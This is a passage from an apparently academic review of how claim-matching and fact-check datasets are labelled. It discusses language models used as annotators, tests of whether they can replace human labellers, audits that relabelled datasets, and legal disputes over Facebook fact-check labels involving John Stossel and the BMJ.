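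Two people also labeled 300 of the statements by hand, and the settled labels based on the discussions matched theirs 90.3% of the time. This is good evidence for the combined procedure, but it does not show that either model could work alone, because a person decided 40% of the labels in the full set. If all the settled labels were correct, GPT-5-mini alone would have been right on about 80% of statements and Claude on 77%.

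The person never saw the statements on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared would go unnoticed. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot rule out a bias common to the models and the guidelines. A team that uses this method should also have people label a random sample of the statements on which the models agree.

They also offer a "high agreement" subset of 175 statements that received the same label from the discussion and the paper. This subset is weaker evidence of agreement than its name suggests, because chance alone would produce about 163 such matches, given how often each label occurs in the two sets.

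### Labels from one model as a test for another

Shared mistakes do more damage when researchers use a model's labels as the correct answers for judging other software. Panchendrarajan and colleagues used only models to label the largest part of MultiClaimNet, their collection of grouped claims. They prompted seven models to judge whether two claims "discuss the same claim", kept the three models whose answers agreed most with one another, and counted a pair as a match only if all three answers were yes.

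Requiring unanimity is a sensible way to avoid joining unrelated groups. Choosing models because they agree is riskier, since models can also agree by making the same mistakes. The three models agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of the first set of pairs but only 41% to 69% of a later, harder set. Two coin tosses would agree half the time, so at least two of the models must have applied very different standards to the harder pairs.

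Researchers can now use these groups to test other systems. A system loses credit for correctly joining two claims if one of the three models wrongly rejected the pair, and gains credit for making the same mistakes as the models. The scores therefore partly measure how closely a system resembles the three models.

A model can also influence a test when it is used to filter the test's contents. Arora and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to remove notes that depended on a picture or video before their annotators saw the rest. In a check against human labels, a person would have kept 12.4% of the notes it marked for removal. At that rate, it wrongly removed about 49 of the 398 post-and-note pairs excluded for this reason. If GPT-5.6 tends to misread those pairs, removing them made the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol easier.

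Zhang and colleagues were right to keep human labels for their test. They trained a smaller model on 50,000 comments that Claude had labelled, then tested it on 100 comments that the students had labelled. The smaller model classified 91% of them correctly. Judging by the published scores, it missed about three of the 15 corrections and wrongly flagged about six of the other 85 comments.

That error rate is low for a single comment, but it casts doubt on the finding that 99.4% of misleading posts received a correction before the first note. At six false alarms per 85 comments, a post with 100 comments and no real correction would still appear to have about seven. The posts in the study averaged about 1,200 comments, so almost all of them would appear to have been corrected early even if none were. Zhang and colleagues also counted comments that link to a fact-checking site, which are easier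 to identify correctly. They found such comments on only 359 of the 1,841 posts, and about half of those comments came before the first note.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

The case for replacing human annotators with language models is that people disagree too, so it is unfair to expect a model to score perfectly. If a model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, it should be just as good an annotator, and it costs far less.

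Arora and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this comparison. If the pairs on which both annotators agreed kept their labels, the annotators' first answers identified, on average, 87% of the final matches and wrongly accepted 2.8% of the non-matches. In the 300-pair test, Sol wrongly accepted 2.7% of the non-matches but found only 65% of the matches. The comparison favours the annotators because the final labels came from their own answers, so any pair they both misjudged counts as correct. A third person working only from the written rules might well find fewer than 87% of the matches.

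Human disagreement also limits how accurately models can be evaluated. A model's correct answer counts as an error when the gold label is wrong, so when two models score near the level of human agreement, researchers cannot tell from the scores which is better.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person's answers, and then the model's, with those of the remaining annotators. The model passes if, for at least half of the annotators, it does about as well as the person left out or better, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost.

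A newer test removes the requirement that the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human labels each, replace one of the three with the model's label, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples:

alpha with the model > alpha without it − 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

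If people reach an alpha of 0.6, for example, alpha with the model must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness for which human alpha was 0.90.

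In one image dataset with known correct answers, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The test often needed only about 100 items, though it needs more for yes-or-no questions such as match labels.

Passing the test means little when human annotators hardly agree, because the test becomes more lenient as they disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. If most annotators accept a note just because it is on the right topic, a model that does the same will pass.

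The test also replaces only one label in three. Passing it supports using a model alongside two human annotators, which is a much smaller step than letting the model label a whole dataset alone. The two people can outvote a model that keeps making the same mistake, but if the model works alone, its mistakes stay in the dataset, and running it again will usually repeat them.

None of the 20 datasets is about claim matching, and the main match datasets lack the labels the test needs. Arora and colleagues used two annotators per pair, and Vykopal and colleagues used one. Pikuliak and colleagues came closer by having three people judge each of 3,390 search results. A team with similar data could run the test on a few hundred pairs, including many that share a topic but make different claims. It could also have people recheck some of the pairs on which everyone agreed.

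## When a published label is disputed

After a dataset's labels are published, other researchers may reread the items and reach different answers, and people whose posts carry a warning may object to it. Someone then has to choose between the original judgement and the competing one.

### An audit of 14 datasets

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and its label records whether the document supports the statement. Labeling an item resembles choosing a verdict, except that nobody has to search for the evidence.

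At four minutes an item, one person would have needed about 117 hours to read everything, so the researchers used language models to pick out suspect labels:

1. Four models judged every item and explained their answers. At least one of them contradicted the label on about 40% of items.
2. Another model checked whether each of those explanations covered the whole statement, reached a conclusion that followed, and took sound steps on the way. Explanations for 344 items passed all three checks.
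3. Two of five authors read each of these items together with the model's explanation. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

When neither reader saw anything debatable, they treated the original label as wrong if both accepted the model's reasoning, and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They classed everything else as ambiguous. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they reviewed many of their disagreements to correct mistakes. They ended with 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous items and 68 model errors.

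Wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered out many vague statements and balanced the labels. They also did not read the other 1,405 items, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

They put the 159 ambiguous items in a dataset called GrayFacts and everything else, with the wrong labels corrected, in ClearFacts. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two labels, out of 100, for the five systems that ranked highest before the audit:

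| System | Before the audit (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The most convincing change is relative to o1, which MiniCheck led by 0.7 points before the audit and trailed by 4.2 afterwards. MiniCheck's gap to R1-Llama on ClearFacts is only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance with about 1,600 items.

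The audit may also have favoured systems that resemble the four models that flagged the labels, because a label could change only if one of those four had contradicted it. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them, and models often share mistakes.

The GrayFacts scores, which use the original labels, support the same conclusion. o1 scored 9.4, far below chance, so it must have contradicted the original label almost every time. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous items. Their selection method is probably a bigger reason, because an item could enter GrayFacts only if one of the four models had contradicted its label. MiniCheck had the highest score on these items, so removing them hurt it most. That may explain two or three points of its five-point swing against o1.

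Annotators could resolve some of the 159 ambiguous items by looking up a fact. Seo and colleagues attribute the ambiguity in a fifth of them to missing knowledge. In one, an annotator has to know that "United" and "Red Devils" both refer to the football club Manchester United. The two thirds that involve vague wording or a document with incomplete or indirect information are harder to settle.

### Three students and 227 replies

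*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) relabelled part of four datasets of conversations in which a reference document accompanies each reply. The original labels apply to whole replies. For the new labels, a language model split each reply into separate claims, and three linguistics students corrected the list. The students then labelled each claim as verifiable, contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions and personal experience) or an abstention, such as "I don't know". A reply counted as verifiable only if every claim in it was verifiable.

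The students contradicted the original label on 60 of 227 replies, or 26.4%. In 52 of these cases, the dataset had labeled the reply verifiable and the students found it unverifiable. They upheld only 30 "verifiable" labels, so they overturned more than 60% of the ones they checked. The rate in the full datasets is probably lower, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately included 40 conversations in which a model had detected a contradiction or an abstention.

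An example from the students' annotation screen shows how splitting a reply into claims can change its label. A speaker claims to be an engineer who knows a little about accounting, "like how modern accounting was established in 1494". The document confirms the date but doesn't mention the speaker's job. Someone judging the whole reply might call it verifiable because its one checkable fact is right, while someone judging claim by claim would have to call it unverifiable.

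Lewis and colleagues report that 34 of the 52 replies contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The 34 look like mistakes in the original labels, although only the first author sorted the cases. The correct labels for the other 18 depend on whether the rules should treat a reply as unverifiable because it contains an opinion. Lewis and colleagues accept that different instructions or framing may have contributed to the change.

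The new labels would change test scores considerably. A system that always answered "unverifiable" would be right on about 63% of these replies under the original labels and 83% under the students' labels.

### Whether the second judges should prevail

The two projects changed labels in opposite directions. Most corrections in ClearFacts changed "not supported" to "supported", while nearly all of the students' changes made the label stricter. Both sets of changes could be right, since the datasets were different, but each procedure also encouraged the kind of change it produced. Seo and colleagues read explanations from models that tended to answer "supported", and the students' rule let a single doubtful claim outweigh all the others in a reply.

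The best reason to trust the second judges is that they looked more closely. Seo and colleagues had an explanation to test against the document, and the students had a specific question about each claim. The students also agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832), which is good evidence that they applied their rule consistently. But the original annotators may have applied a different rule just as consistently.

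The second judges, who also wrote the audit, were not neutral either. They knew that a model had flagged every label they read, and they saw the case against each label but no matching case for it. A fairer test would mix in items that no model had flagged, hide the original label and show an argument for each answer.

A correction should replace the published label when the original annotators made a checkable mistake, such as getting a sum wrong. If later annotators just read the text differently, the dataset should keep both answers, for example in a soft label.

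### A claim John Stossel said he had not made

In September 2020, the journalist John Stossel posted a video on Facebook about that year's forest fires in California. He says in the video that climate change has "made things worse", but concludes that "bad policies were the biggest cause of this year's fires". Facebook added a "Missing Context" label. Viewers who clicked through reached an article by Climate Feedback, a website run by the French organisation Science Feedback. The article rated the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." as misleading.

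Stossel sued Facebook's owner Meta and the fact-checker Science Feedback for defamation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described both sides' arguments in its order in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022). Stossel said the label and article together claimed he denied that climate change causes fires, when his video acknowledged its role. He did not object to the words "Missing Context" themselves. He also challenged a "Partly False" label on a second video, which he said contained no false facts. The defendants replied that nobody could reasonably take their statements for provable assertions of fact.

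The court agreed with the defendants. It found that the label attributed the claim to the video, not to Stossel, and that a reviewer could reasonably find the claim there. Even if the label reflected on him, it expressed the reviewer's interpretation, which the court considered "not capable of being proved true or false". The linked article also disclosed the facts behind the rating. The judge dismissed the case in October 2022 without allowing Stossel to amend his complaint. In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, Goldman (2022) considers the ruling another example of how linking to sources can turn a statement into protected opinion.

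The first part of this dispute is about claim matching. The article addressed several Facebook posts from that month, and Stossel complained that his video did not make the claim the article checked. He was right by Full Fact's strict definition, because his conclusion could be true while the checked claim was false. This would be the case if bad policy caused two thirds of the damage and climate change one third. The match is defensible by a definition based on usefulness, because the article would help a viewer who came away thinking climate change played no part.

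The court ruled only that the match was an interpretation for which Stossel could not sue under US defamation law. It did not choose between these definitions. A dataset built partly from Facebook's warnings, such as MultiClaim, could still record such a pair as a plain match.

### A true article that misled some readers

In November 2021, the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported allegations of poor research practices at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the 153 sites in the trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The US fact-checker Lead Stories rated the article "Missing Context". Coombes and Davies (2022), who give the journal's side in *Facebook versus the BMJ*, point out that Lead Stories found no factual errors, yet wrote in its headline that the BMJ "did NOT reveal disqualifying and ignored reports of flaws". The fact-check's web address contained "hoax-alert".

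In *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, Miller (2021) replies that the rating exists for content that is true but might mislead. He argues that the BMJ's headline should have made clear that the problems concerned three sites, and that the article gave Pfizer, Ventavia and the regulator no opportunity to respond. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) adds examples of readers who drew conclusions the article did not support. Some posts accused Pfizer itself of fraud, and a French politician called for the vaccine to be suspended.

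These examples show that some people misread the article, but not how many. Lead Stories counted well over 120,000 reactions, comments and shares on Facebook but quoted only a few posts, some from activists who may have wanted to misread it. A survey of ordinary readers would be better evidence.

Facebook's messages made the dispute worse. Lead Stories had chosen "Missing Context", but Coombes and Davies report that administrators of one group received a warning about "partly false" information. Miller believed that his rating did not reduce an article's reach, which was consistent with Facebook's published rules. But in 2020 Facebook had notified Stossel that fewer people were seeing his video because of the same rating.

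Researchers can introduce a similar error when they simplify verdicts. If they label every post with a warning as misinformation, the BMJ article is listed as false in their dataset, although the fact-checker never called it false.

### What the author meant and what readers understood

Stossel and the BMJ both defended what they had stated, while the fact-checkers judged what an audience might conclude. Lead Stories illustrates its approach with an invented news item about a man seen holding an axe near a deadly house fire. Every sentence could be true, but readers might think the man is a murderer when he is a firefighter. A fact-checker who judged only the stated facts would let the story pass.

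If a text is labeled according to what readers conclude from it, the label can depend on who reads it. If the BMJ article had circulated only among trial specialists, few might have misunderstood it. The same text could deserve a warning one week and not the next as its audience changes, and annotators who see only the text cannot tell who its audience is.

The critics also judged the labels by how readers would understand them. Stossel argued that a reasonable reader would take the fact-check to mean that he denied climate change played any role. The BMJ objected to the impression that "hoax-alert" and the stamp "Flaws Reviewed" gave of its article. A fact-checker who holds authors responsible for foreseeable misunderstandings should accept the same responsibility for labels.

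The right test depends on what the label is for. A public warning is meant to help readers, so their likely understanding should count, as in the reasonable-reader definition that Arora and colleagues use. A label that attributes a claim to a named person needs a stricter test, based on that person's words. Intent matters mainly for jokes and irony, and annotators can only infer it. An author's later explanation is useful evidence, though the author has a reason to deny an embarrassing implication.

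### Where a correction can reach

When the BMJ complained, Meta referred the journal to its advice for publishers, which told them to appeal to the fact-checker within a week. The organisation that had chosen the rating therefore also decided the appeal. The fact-checker, Lead Stories, asked people to leave the disputed post and its web address unchanged, because otherwise nobody could change the rating. They then had to send an email reporting a correction or arguing that the post was not misleading.

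Lead Stories refused to withdraw its fact-check, and Meta would not intervene. The BMJ complained to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers, and planned to approach Meta's Oversight Board, which hears only a few cases. When Coombes and Davies published their account in January 2022, the network had not answered the complaint and readers still had trouble sharing the article.

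A German user had more success in court after Facebook marked a Covid-19 post he shared in September 2020 as misinformation. In *Zulässigkeit und Folgen der Kennzeichnung von Nutzerbeiträgen als Fehlinformation auf sozialen Plattformen* (2024), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held that Facebook's contract with its users gave it no valid basis for such labels, whether or not the post was true. The court ordered Facebook to remove the label and delete the violation from the user's stored data.

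That correction took three and a half years to reach Facebook's own records, and the order did not cover copies of the label that others might have made. Neither the German nor the US court decided whether the disputed label was accurate, so a researcher can't treat either outcome as a better gold label.

Research datasets have no equivalent of a court order to compel corrections. Seo and colleagues released their corrections as a new dataset, ClearFacts, and Lewis and colleagues put theirs in their own project's online repository. Anyone can use these corrections, but they do not change the original datasets. Eleven of the 14 sources in the audit came from an existing collection, which had copied items from earlier datasets. A wrong label corrected in ClearFacts can therefore remain in both the collection and the earlier dataset. Software trained on the old label is also unaffected until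 someone retrains it, and published scores stay the same.

If every item had a permanent identification number, and anyone who copied the item also copied the number, a maintainer could publish a short list of changed labels for users to apply to their own copies. Users would still have to look for the list, and someone would have to keep the dataset up to date for years after the project's funding ended.

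### Who decides, and what to record

Everyone who might settle a dispute has a drawback. The post's author knows what the post was meant to convey but has an interest in the result. The original annotators know their rules but would be judging their own work. A platform can change the label at once, but it may be paying the fact-checker, as Meta paid Lead Stories. Outside researchers are more independent but may apply a different definition, as the students probably did with opinions.

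One workable arrangement is to let anyone object to a label and have people who did not help assign it judge the objection under the dataset's published rules. If the objection is to the rules themselves, the maintainers should answer it separately, because changing a rule may affect thousands of other labels.

The dataset should also keep a record of the dispute. For Stossel's first video, it might look like this:

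| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checked claim | Poor management causes forest fires, and climate change does not |
| Original label | Match, from the fact-check linked to Facebook's warning |
| Relevant passages | Climate change made things worse; bad policies were the biggest cause |
| Objection | The video does not deny that climate change plays a role |
| Definition in dispute | Same claim, or fact-check useful to viewers |
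| Outcome | Defamation case dismissed in October 2022; court did not decide which definition of a match applies |
| Current label | Disputed: no match under the first definition, match under the second |

With these entries, someone counting how often people deny the role of climate change could leave the video out, and someone building a tool to suggest useful fact-checks could keep it. The original label and the date of any change should stay in the record so that researchers can reproduce results based on the earlier version.
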